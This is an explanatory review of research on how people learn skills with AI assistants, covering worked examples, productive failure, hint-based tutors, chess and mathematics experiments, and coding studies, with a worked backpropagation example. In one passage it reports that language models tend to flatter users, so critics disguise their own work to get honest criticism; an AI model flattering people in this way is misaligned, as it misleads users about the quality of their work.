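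The studies don't establish exactly when to stop using examples, because no sharp line separates low from high prior knowledge. The point may also come later in some subjects. *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* cites research on legal and clinical cases in which examples helped both beginners and advanced learners, perhaps because such loosely structured skills take longer to acquire. So a programmer might outgrow worked examples of loops within a few days but still learn from worked examples of software design years later.

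### Attempts before explanations

Manu Kapur's research on "productive failure" seems to support the opposite order, with practice before theory. In this method, students first try to solve a problem that requires an idea they haven't been taught. Most fail, and then the teacher explains the idea. For example, a teacher might ask students to invent a way of measuring which of two footballers scores more consistently, and only then introduce standard deviation.

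*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) pooled 53 studies with 166 comparisons between solving problems before instruction and the reverse order, and found a moderate advantage for solving problems first. Kapur developed productive failure, so he is not neutral, but the number of comparisons makes the result hard to dismiss.

The advantage of trying first has limits, which Tanmay Sinha discusses in Tech & Learning's *Study*. Second and fifth graders did not benefit in the same way as older students. Explaining first worked equally well for learning a procedure, such as computing a standard deviation. Trying first helped students understand why the steps work and apply the idea to a different kind of problem.

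A course at ETH Zurich provides a more striking figure but weaker evidence. Lecturers offered exercises designed for productive failure before five key lectures each semester, and about 60% of students chose to do them. In the past, 55% of students had passed the course. According to *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), the success rate among those who did the exercises was "20 percent higher", which could mean 66% or 75%, depending on whether the writer meant percent or percentage points. Either way, students who volunteer for extra work would probably have done better than average anyway.

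### How the results fit together

Sweller's and Kapur's results on whether beginners should struggle with problems conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers compared different things. Sweller and Cooper, whose results seem to be evidence against struggling, compared studying solutions with spending the time solving problems. Kapur, whose results seem to favor it, gave everyone the explanation and changed only whether it came before or after they tried the problems.

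Studies of worked examples and productive failure also found benefits on different tests. Sweller and Cooper's students did better on problems like the ones they had studied, but no better on altered ones. Productive failure gave no advantage on procedures, but helped students apply an idea elsewhere. This suggests using worked examples to learn a procedure quickly, and trying problems first to understand what the procedure is for. Karpathy has students guess before he shows them a solution, because they appreciate it more once they have tried the problem. Patel suggested to him that trying first also gives students a better idea of the possible moves and why only one achieves the goal.

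Practice becomes more important as learners advance. Atkinson and colleagues use Anderson and others' four-stage account of skill, in which learners first imitate examples, then follow rules they can state, then perform smoothly, and finally often recall solutions from memory. Studying examples is most useful in the first stage and at the start of the second, but learners have to solve problems to reach smooth performance. This agrees with Taatgen and Lee's model, in which new routines form only when the learner uses the rules.

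Put together, the studies suggest the following order for most adults learning a technical skill:

1. Try the problem briefly, for perhaps 10 or 20 minutes, if you know enough to make a start.
2. Study an explanation and one or two worked examples.
3. Solve a similar problem with the example out of sight.
4. Solve altered problems, and stop studying examples once you can predict their steps.

This order is an inference from separate lines of research, and the time limit in step 1 is only a guess. A learner who can't begin should skip that step because, as Bjork warned, a difficulty the learner can't overcome teaches little. A learner can use the order on a whole task, such as a complete program, or on a part, such as a single calculus exercise.

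### What AI changes

Learners used to need a teacher, a well-chosen book or a patient friend to get a good explanation of a point that confused them. An AI assistant can now give one in seconds, and then another with a different example. This weakens Skycak's objection to starting with the whole task, because learners can fill gaps as soon as they find them, and an assistant can draft the list of prerequisites that a beginner couldn't.

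Skycak accepts the last point for at least some subjects. *How to Generate a Specific, Actionable Upskilling Path in ANY Domain* describes how Raphael Traviss, who had been stuck at the same level in portrait painting for years, used an AI research tool to produce a graded sequence of skills. The AI may have produced the plan in minutes, but Traviss then followed it for ten hours a week over five months, more than 200 hours in total. He improved so much that a professional-level artist in his painting group noticed. Skycak thinks a good syllabus is a large part of succeeding in a subject like this, but he doubts that a chatbot is the best source of lessons and exercises.

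It is less clear that explanations in conversation teach better than explanations on a page. Hahn, Falkenberg and colleagues tested this with 86 students learning Gauss's law, which relates an electric field to the charge that produces it (*AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics*, 2026). They randomly assigned nine classes to work through an example with a chatbot that could answer questions and discuss their reasoning, to study the same example as a PDF, or to use the lecture script. All three groups improved on a test of concepts, with no significant difference between them (*p* = 0.07).

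Four weeks later, the PDF group scored well above the lecture-script group, but the chatbot group did not differ significantly from the PDF group. These results are shaky because fewer students took the later test, and the groups that took it differed beforehand. The study was also too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. The chatbot ran on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2025, far weaker than the best models of 2026. A stronger tutor might do better, particularly if it could work out what each student was missing. Karpathy told Patel that his Korean teacher did this after a short conversation and that no language model he had tried came close, but he was also judging older models.

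In both versions of the example, students were asked to stop at certain points and explain the physics in their own words. Hahn and colleagues included these questions because earlier research had found that successful learners explain the steps of an example to themselves and try to anticipate the next one. The questions may be why the PDF did so well. If so, learners could get much of the benefit of a tutor by stopping to answer such questions, whether a person or an AI wrote the explanation.

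Easy access to explanations can also make learners overconfident. They can read a dozen clear accounts of a method in an hour, follow every one, and come away believing that they can use it. Doing enough exercises to use it still takes about as long as it used to, so it is easy to put off. *Yes, You Need To Work Through Concrete Examples*, published on Skycak's website, describes people who go into machine learning without ever doing the calculations and only "vaguely know" what its basic methods are. Nanda told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that people are often too passive with language models. They ask for a summary of a paper, although it is very hard to tell from reading a summary whether they have understood the paper.

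Only part of this argument has good evidence. The research that Soderstrom and Bjork reviewed shows that people misjudge their learning when practice goes smoothly. Hahn and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which students relied uncritically on solutions from ChatGPT. But the claim that easy access to explanations leads people to practise less is an inference, and so is the claim that AI explanations produce more false confidence than a well-written book. One result counts against the argument. When Hahn and colleagues let students choose their own materials for a later homework assignment, 62–71% of each group used only the PDF, and at most 8% used only the chatbot. However, the students reported only on the materials the researchers had provided, so they may also have used other chatbots.

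AI explanations can also teach people a good deal. They seem to have helped some programmers who asked an assistant only conceptual questions, and people whose writing improved after they studied AI-written examples. It makes sense to keep using them and to solve a problem alone after each one. Nanda suggests asking the model for exercises, or summarising a paper for it and asking what the summary gets wrong. Because models tend to flatter, he presents the work as someone else's and asks for harsh criticism. Karpathy finds gaps in his own understanding when he tries to explain something to other people.

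### Learning backpropagation in both orders

Backpropagation is a good test case because the whole calculation fits on half a page. Karpathy's teaching program micrograd does it in about 100 lines of Python, and he says everything else in training a neural network is for efficiency.

Take a network with one input, *x* = 2, and two weights, *w*₁ = 0.5 and *w*₂ = 3. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The network should output 1. It calculates:

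- a middle value, *h* = *w*₁ × *x* = 1
- an output, *p* = *w*₂ × *h* = 3
- an error, *L* = (*p* − 1)² = 4

To reduce the error, we need to know how fast it changes as each weight changes. The notation d*L*/d*w*₁ stands for that rate in the case of *w*₁. Backpropagation starts at the error and works backwards, multiplying the rates along the way:

- d*L*/d*p* = 2 × (*p* − 1) = 4
- d*L*/d*w*₂ = 4 × *h* = 4
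- d*L*/d*h* = 4 × *w*₂ = 12
- d*L*/d*w*₁ = 12 × *x* = 24

Both rates are positive, so both weights should go down. If we lower each weight by 0.01 times its rate, *w*₁ becomes 0.26 and *w*₂ becomes 2.96. The output is then about 1.54, and the error falls from 4 to about 0.29.

Suppose that the learner can program but has forgotten most of their school calculus. In the prerequisite-first order, each explanation comes before the attempt:

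| Step | What the AI does | What the learner does alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explains derivatives and the chain rule, which is the reason for multiplying the rates | Finds ten derivatives on paper |
| 2 | Shows the calculation above | Repeats it with new numbers and the example hidden |
| 3 | Explains how a program can store each step | Writes the program from an empty file |
| 4 | Explains how to repeat the adjustment many times | Trains a small network and finds out why it fails when it does |

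In the whole-task-first order, the learner starts with a working network and makes an attempt before each explanation:

| Step | What the AI does | What the learner does alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplies a working program, but no explanation | Runs it and changes the settings |
| 2 | Nothing | Tries to invent a way to tell which direction each weight should move |
| 3 | Shows the calculation above and compares it with the learner's idea | Repeats it with new numbers and the example hidden |
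| 4 | Explains whatever calculus the learner turns out to lack | Does exercises on that calculus only |
| 5 | Answers questions about errors, but writes no code | Writes the program from an empty file |

In step 1, a learner who multiplies the rates by 0.5 instead of 0.01 will see a single adjustment raise the error from 4 to 576, and may wonder why. In step 2, many programmers would think of changing one weight slightly, running the network again and seeing whether the error went up. This works, since raising *w*₁ by 0.001 raises the error by about 0.024, which matches the rate of 24. But it takes one extra run per weight, so a network with a million weights would need a million extra runs for each adjustment. A learner who has run into this problem can see why it matters that backpropagation finds every rate in a single backward pass. If an assistant explains backpropagation in step 1,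 the learner doesn't get to discover this for themselves.

The whole-task-first order probably suits this learner better, because they know enough to make a useful attempt and lack only one piece of mathematics. Someone who is shaky on algebra would get stuck in step 4 and keep finding new gaps, as Skycak predicts, so they should take the prerequisite-first order. Someone who used calculus last month can skip the derivative exercises in either order, since the expertise reversal effect suggests that more explanation would only hinder them.

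Whichever order they choose, the learner should then try a problem that differs from the example. Suppose the network uses the same weight, *w* = 1, in both places, with the input still 2 and the target still 1, so the output is 2 and the error is 1. The backward pass reaches *w* twice and gives a rate of 4 each time. A learner who has only memorised the steps may let the second 4 overwrite the first and answer 4. The correct answer is 8, because changing *w* affects the error through both places and the two rates add up. The learner can check this without an assistant by raising *w* to 1.001, which raises the error by about 0.008.

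## When to let an assistant help with reasoning and mathematics

Learners usually have access to an assistant that can do most practice exercises in seconds. For each problem, they have to decide whether to ask for help, how long to work first, and whether to request the answer, a hint or an explanation. Researchers have tested all of these choices in experiments, mainly with school mathematics, puzzles and chess. The experiments used older AI models than today's best, but this matters less than it would in a test of what AI can do, because handing over the work is at least as easy with a stronger assistant.

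### Whether to ask

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested how a few minutes of AI help affect what people can do immediately afterwards. The researchers recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model had been given each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

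| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions at all, Liu and colleagues removed anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone with GPT-5 could pass that check by copying. They removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left the first group with a larger share of people who were good at math. If none of the removed people would have solved a single test problem, putting them back would give 54% for the group without AI and 55% for the AI group, eliminating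 the gap.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared and using the results to decide whom to exclude. The group without AI also got a sidebar, with three solved examples, and lost it when the other group lost the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which is about a fifth of a problem per person on a three-problem test. The gap was still statistically significant (*p* = 0.019), but the rise in skipping was not (*p* = 0.24). So the better of the two fraction experiments supports the claim that people did worse alone, but provides little evidence that they gave up more easily.

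The reading experiment used practice questions for the SAT, an American university entrance test. People answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three alone. Both differences were significant here, but the skipping result is based on few skipped questions, roughly 20 in the AI group and two or three in the other.

It is also unclear why participants skipped questions. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence, because wrong answers carried no penalty. In *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the blogger Glessmer (2026) objects that participants earned the same however well they did, and had little reason to start thinking hard when they suddenly lost the AI. The reason for skipping matters to the main result too, because skips counted as wrong answers, and extra skipping could account for up to about half of the gap in each experiment.

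Even at face value, these results don't show that anyone lost a skill. The group without AI had just done 11 or 12 fraction problems unaided, one of which, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, came up again in the test. The AI group had missed some or all of that practice. The test also came only minutes after the practice, and Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the difference would last even a few hours.

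In a much longer chess experiment by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, more than 200 chess club members trained for 12 weeks against a computer opponent set to their level. According to the project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the program alerted every player to important positions without revealing the best move, and gave feedback after the player moved. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation. Players without the button improved by 64%, and players with it by 30%.

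Part of the gap came from practising less. According to *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers, players with the button completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that pressing it made training feel less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to games played, 24% fewer games would reduce a 64% gain to about 49%. Since practice usually brings diminishing returns, the missing games probably explain less than half of the gap.

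The rest seems to come from skipping the hard thinking. The harm was concentrated in requests for help with positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. Help with very easy positions, or with positions far beyond the player, made little difference. This finding is less secure than the main one because the players chose when to ask for help, but it fits the idea that people learn most from problems they can just about solve.

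Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the gap was still there in tests some weeks after the training ended. Strong players were as prone to overusing the button as weak ones, though players who had spent more hours a week on chess beforehand lost less. Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than club members outside the programme. Those members were not a randomised comparison group, but it looks as though training with too much help was still better than no extra training.

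Chess players are also unusually tempted to copy a program's answer, because it is nearly always right and copying it helps to win the current game. A learner working through a mathematics textbook with an AI assistant faces much the same temptation. Someone using an assistant to think through a career change has no such answer to copy.

When a skill is worth keeping, it is reasonable to ask an assistant freely about problems that are trivial or out of reach, and to hold off on those one could solve with some effort. It is often hard to tell which is which without trying, so it makes sense to start each problem alone.

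### How long to work first

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) studied this with logic puzzles in which five clues determined the order of six objects. The 124 people in the analysis worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with help available to some of them, then alone again for about eight minutes. The "AI" was a button, not a language model. Pressing it revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object, with a small point penalty.

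Wu and colleagues measured each person's "solo share":

solo share = time spent on a puzzle before asking for help ÷ total time spent on that puzzle

They averaged this over all the puzzles a person tried in the 20 minutes. Someone who never asked had a solo share of 1.

A person can ask for more help than someone else and still do far more of the reasoning, which solo share reflects and a count of requests does not. Suppose two people each spend four minutes on a puzzle. One presses the button once, after 20 seconds, and has a solo share of 0.08. The other works for three minutes before pressing the button three times, and has a solo share of 0.75.

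People who spent a larger share of their time working alone improved more between the first and last sessions. Each extra minute of solo work, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the last session. The number of requests for help was unrelated to improvement once Wu and colleagues controlled for starting ability. Their explanation is that help does harm when it replaces a person's own reasoning. An early request can replace nearly all of that reasoning, while a request after three minutes of elimination may replace only the last step.

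The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. People chose when to ask for help, so those who waited longer may have enjoyed the puzzles more. The estimated effect of solo share was 0.125 on the researchers' scale of ability, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246, which only just excludes zero. Solo share also predicted the results of people left out of the calculation only slightly better than the number of requests did. Of the 124 people, 75 had the same solo share because they never asked for help, 42 of them because they had no help button.

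In the randomised part of the experiment, a solved puzzle earned one point. Each request for help took away 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another, while a third group had no help button. People who lost 0.1 points per request made about twice as many requests as those who lost 0.18 (6.7 against 3.3). Their rate of correct placements rose by 1.32 a minute, against 1.95 in the group without help. But Wu and colleagues report only *p* < 0.10 for both differences, on a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the expected direction. On the more usual two-sided test, the values would be roughly 0.14 and 0.2, and most researchers would not count either difference as a finding.

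A clearer difference appeared in the last session, when people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who had never had any help (*p* = 0.01). Cheap help may therefore have left people slower at the puzzles, but accuracy was about the same in all three groups.

In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues had some people attempt each practice problem before seeing the answer, and showed others the answer first. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-4. The explanations helped people learn, and helped most when people had tried the problem first. This fits Kapur's results on productive failure.

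#### Reasoning against the clock

Most reasoning outside a classroom has no answer key, and often there is a deadline. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to play a city councillor deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of mixed relevance and reliability, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision. A GPT-4o chatbot was available for the first third of the time, the last third, throughout, or not at all.

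Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements about whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for errors, repetition and made-up content.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled (of 7), 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
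| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes had higher averages if they began alone. This reversal was statistically significant overall, but no two of the 30-minute groups differed significantly in essay score, so the advantage of starting alone is less certain than the advantage of early help when time is short. Except in the group without a chatbot, the essay scores measure assisted performance.

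Recall is a better measure of what people learned themselves. After 30 minutes, people who had access to the chatbot throughout remembered the main points of about two documents, compared with three for people who worked without it. They were also worse at judging which documents to trust. People who started with the chatbot seem to have gained little from the extra time. They produced hardly any more arguments of their own in 30 minutes than in 10, whereas people who started alone produced about two more.

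With 30 minutes, the group given late access to the chatbot made about as many valid arguments as the group given no access, but its essays were less one-sided. Eight of its 48 members had argued only against the company's offer before they got the chatbot, and then added an average of 2.2 arguments in favour. Anyone thinking through a decision could copy this by writing down their view and the reasons for it before asking an assistant for the best arguments on the other side.

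### Answer, hint or explanation

The best-known comparison between giving students answers and giving them hints is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which studied nearly a thousand Turkish high school students in mathematics practice sessions under three conditions. One group used GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions to protect learning. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, GPT Tutor drew on teachers' input and guided students with hints instead of giving answers directly. The third group had only traditional resources such as their textbook.

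During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than with traditional resources alone. On the later exam, which students took without AI, the GPT Base group's grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had AI. The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of this harm.

GPT Base sometimes gave wrong answers, and PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students copied them without understanding the material. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but that alone wouldn't solve the problem. The assistant in Liu and colleagues' experiments had the correct solutions, and people still did worse afterwards. The moves revealed in the chess study were also good. The chess study and the school experiment share two authors, so they aren't independent of each other, but Liu and colleagues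 are a separate team.

Liu and colleagues also asked people in their second experiment how they had used GPT-5. The results look like a strong case for hints:

| Main use of GPT-5 | People | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No access (comparison group) | 277 | 77% | 7% |

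Performance dropped mainly among people who had asked for answers. Those who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had the AI. But people chose for themselves how to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In the table, people who had access and ignored it solved 89%, while people with no access solved 77%, although both groups had practised without AI. Using GPT-5 can't explain that 12-point difference. It probably reflects who chose to ignore it, along with some luck in a group of 37. Who chose each use could also explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers. All the groups had scored about the same on the pretest, but three easy problems are a weak measure of ability or interest.

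The answer-seekers also scored 11 percentage points lower on the final test than on their own pretest. They may not have lost skill, because the pretest had only one-step problems and two of the three final problems had more steps. People without AI kept their scores level despite the harder problems, probably because they had been practising.

#### What hints can add

GPT Tutor protected students from harm, but it doesn't seem to have taught them much more than the textbook did. Their practice grades more than doubled, with little gain on the exam. An experiment with a dedicated tutor called Iris had similar results. Both Iris and ordinary ChatGPT raised scores on the exercise itself, but neither group learned more than students without AI, as measured by a supervised test.

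Hints do seem better than no help at all. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a study of 274 people practising mathematics, in which those who got help from an early version of ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who got none. Someone with no textbook and nobody to ask may therefore gain far more from an assistant that gives hints than the Turkish students did.

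Learning to ask better questions may help too. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a tool that guides people towards targeted requests while they solve problems. Its users kept what they had learned, while the comparison group's gains declined. One participant described the aim as a middle ground where "I do not have to stay stuck" but still have to learn. The experiment was small, though, and people's ratings of how well they could manage their own learning improved no more with HelpCoach than without it.

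In 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT and Anthropic added a learning mode to Claude. In both, the assistant is meant to ask questions and give guidance before solutions. They resemble GPT Tutor, so they are probably a better default for practice than an ordinary chat. But GPT Tutor had help from teachers who knew the course, which a general-purpose mode lacks. A student at home can also switch the mode off or open another assistant when the questions become annoying.

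Asking for an explanation can be less safe than asking for a hint, depending on what the explanation contains. Kumar and colleagues found that an explanation with the answer was better than the answer alone, but everyone in that comparison saw the answer. Players who could ask the chess program to reveal moves learned much less than players who had to find their own, even though the program explained the moves it revealed. An explanation of the general idea, such as what it means to divide by a fraction, leaves the learner with a problem to solve, but a full solution to the problem at hand does not, however clearly the assistant explains it.

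### Why free access sometimes helps

Restricting access to an assistant does not help students in every experiment. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, preregistered the prediction that students learn more if they have to read before they can ask questions. They gave 334 students in Berlin 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. One randomly chosen group had only the text, another could also use a tutor based on GPT-4 throughout, and the rest got the tutor after 10 minutes. Everyone then took a 25-question multiple-choice test without the text or the tutor.

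The prediction failed. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.34 standard deviations above those who had only the text, while those with delayed access scored 0.13 above them, which was not a significant difference. According to the paper's opening summary, unrestricted access "significantly" outperformed delayed access, but the difference of 0.21 had a *p*-value of 0.066, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The unrestricted group's average was about 5% higher, or roughly one question at most. The experiment is good evidence that the tutor helped, but weaker evidence that delaying access was a mistake.

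Fischer and colleagues' records of the students' questions suggest a reason. Students with unrestricted access read for nearly six minutes before asking anything, then asked more as they read. Students with delayed access sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available. The delay may have forced them to read on past something they didn't understand, when a quick question would have cleared it up.

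*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) also found gains from free access. In the study, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students with access to GPT-4o and other AI tools later scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a five-question test without AI, a gain of only about a third of a question. They were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. Some of them broke the rules on the first test, but this accounts for only a modest part of the gain.

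These results may differ from those of the chess and mathematics experiments because the assistant could do less of the work for the students. The Berlin students had to understand a text, which a good explanation helps with, and they had no exercises to hand over. In the chess, fraction and school experiments, the practice consisted of problems that the assistant could solve. A student who asks for the value of (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10) can enter the answer without doing the calculation, but one who asks what "consumer surplus" means still has to take in the explanation.

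Contractor and Reyes found a similar split within their experiment. About half of the AI users mainly had it explain things, and their gains on the test lasted the week. About a third had it do the work, such as drafting the essay. Their first essays were better, but the improvement disappeared when they had to write without AI. Students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison has the same weakness as Liu and colleagues' table.

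The two experiments also restricted help in different ways. Fischer and colleagues delayed all help by 10 minutes, whether or not a student was confused. The chess program gave every player timely alerts and withheld only the solutions. So the results don't really conflict on timing. Fischer and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed delay on explanations can hinder students, while the chess results suggest that unlimited access to solutions does harm.

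Duration may matter as well. The Berlin students spent 25 minutes in a supervised laboratory, where they had no other websites to visit and earned money for correct answers. The chess players played at home for 12 weeks, asking for about five moves per game in the first week and 11 in the last. A single-session experiment would have missed this increase. Within the Berlin group, students who said they tended to procrastinate showed no clear benefit from the tutor, though the groups in that comparison were small.

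One trial makes even the case for explanations less certain. *ChatGPT as Cognitive Crutch* tested unrestricted use of ChatGPT during independent study, much as Contractor and Reyes did. Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests* that students who had used it remembered less some weeks later. The results might conflict because of the longer wait before testing, or because the students may have used ChatGPT differently. Until someone settles this, it would be sensible to try to recall the material without help after any session of questions and explanations.

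### Resisting the button

People may overuse an assistant even when they know it harms their learning. The chess players understood this risk, and one told the researchers that overusing the button "won't win me games against humans later on", but they still pressed it more and more. When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the players with the button picked a version with no tips, more than chose any other option.

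*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model of a junior researcher. A tempting option can make a person worse off even if they never use it, because resisting it takes effort. Extra options normally do no such harm, since people can simply ignore them. The model suggests that closing the assistant is better than leaving it open and relying on willpower. It is not a general argument against having AI available, because it also allows AI to increase how much the researcher learns.

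The chess researchers suggest that designers make learners wait 30 seconds for a hint or limit hints per session, but they did not test either idea. Learners can do something similar by working on paper in another room or by allowing themselves three questions per hour. A short wait before each hint differs from the 10-minute lockout in Berlin because it starts when the learner gets stuck.

### One problem from start to finish

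The following procedure combines these results, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It is meant for problems that exercise a skill worth keeping, and would waste time when someone just needs a sum done.

In a standard probability exercise, a bag holds five red balls and three blue ones, and you draw two without putting the first one back. What is the chance of getting at least one blue ball?

1. **Attempt it with the assistant closed.** Keep going as long as you are having new ideas. Suppose you reason that each draw has a 3/8 chance of being blue, add the two chances and get 3/4. To check the method, you try it on a bag with five blue balls and three red. It gives 5/8 + 5/8 = 10/8, which is impossible, because no chance can be greater than 1. After several more minutes you still can't see what is wrong.

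2. **Write down where you are stuck.** For example: "Adding the chances for the two draws gives 3/4, but the same method can give more than 1. What am I adding that I shouldn't?" Writing this sometimes solves the problem. If it doesn't, it gives the assistant something more specific to work with than the whole exercise.

3. **Ask for the smallest useful hint.** Paste in your note and add an instruction such as "Ask me one question that would help me find my mistake. Don't give me the next step or the answer." A good reply would be to ask which outcomes your sum counts twice.

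4. **Close the assistant and finish alone.** The sum counts the case of two blue balls once for each draw, so you have to subtract it once. Its chance is 3/8 × 2/7 = 3/28, and the answer is 3/4 − 3/28 = 9/14, or about 64%. Check it another way if you can. The chance of drawing no blue balls is 5/8 × 4/7 = 5/14, and 1 − 5/14 is also 9/14.

5. **Do a similar problem a few days later, without help.** Change more than the numbers. You might work out the chance of rolling at least one six in three rolls of a die. Adding 1/6 three times gives 1/2, which is the old mistake again. The correct answer is 1 − (5/6)³ = 91/216, or about 42%.

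If the hint in step 3 doesn't help, you can ask for only the next step. If that fails too, you are probably missing an idea and not just a step, and more hints may end up giving you the solution piece by piece. At that point it is better to ask for a full solution to a different problem of the same kind, study it as a worked example, and then return to your own problem with the example out of sight.

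It makes sense to stop and ask sooner when the obstacle is unrelated to the skill itself. If you have forgotten what "without replacement" means, looking it up takes a few seconds and leaves all the reasoning to you. The Berlin experiment suggests that making yourself wait for that kind of help may do more harm than good.

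## Staying able to write, read and debug code

Programmers whose employers expect working features can't do every task without an assistant, as a student can with exercises, so it helps to know which programming skills they still practice when an AI agent writes most of the code.

| Skill | What it involves | When someone directing an agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Turning an intention into working code, starting from an empty file | Rarely |
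| Reading | Working out what existing code does | When they review the agent's changes |
| Debugging | Finding out why a program misbehaves | When the agent can't find the cause |
| Design | Choosing the parts, the data to store and what happens when something fails | Often, though agents can propose designs too |

*Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) cites studies in which developers' effort moved from writing code to specifying, prompting for, evaluating and integrating it. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) reports a similar change among the company's own staff. In August 2025, 55% of the 132 engineers and researchers who answered its survey used Claude for debugging every day, and 42% used it daily to understand code. They mostly kept design for themselves, but some called the boundary between what they delegated and what they kept a "moving target". Design and planning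 rose from 1% to about 10% of the company's use of its coding agent in the six months to August 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

People therefore debug by hand less often, but the bugs they get are harder because the agent has already failed to fix them. Similarly, the operators Bainbridge described took over only when something had gone wrong.

Reviewing code may not preserve the ability to write it. In January 2026, The Decoder reported that Karpathy felt his ability to write code by hand slowly fading. He considers writing code and judging it to be separate abilities, so a good reviewer may lose the ability to write the same code unaided. This is one programmer's impression, but it fits Bjork's point that producing an answer teaches more than seeing one.

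### Learning a new library with and without AI

Programmers often have to learn a new library, a package of ready-made code. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how an AI assistant affects that learning. The 52 participants wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for seven years or longer.

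Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed a line every second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI. In early pilots, many people had broken the rule against using AI.

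The group with AI scored about 50% and the group without it about 65%, according to a chart in Anthropic's summary of the study. The gap was 4.15 points, or about 15% of the points available, though Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%. The gap equals 0.738 standard deviations (*p* = 0.01). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about 77% of the people with it.

The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). The 35-minute limit probably makes the saving look smaller than it was, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. Some people also spent up to 11 minutes in total writing to the assistant. A late-2026 agent could probably do both tasks in a few minutes, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much time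 AI saves now.

The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading, but Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned that comparison. They left code writing out of the quiz, partly because an assistant or a web search can easily correct syntax errors. The group without AI may also have had a small head start. Six of its members got full marks on an earlier test of asynchronous programming, the general technique behind Trio, compared with three in the AI group.

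### Learning from errors

Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median number of errors was three in that group and one in the group with AI. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without any errors, ten had AI.

Many of the errors were typing mistakes, but some came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, `await trio.sleep(1)` pauses a function for a second. Without `await`, the function doesn't pause, and Python warns that the program never waited for the sleep. To fix this, the programmer has to find out what `await` does, which the quiz also tested.

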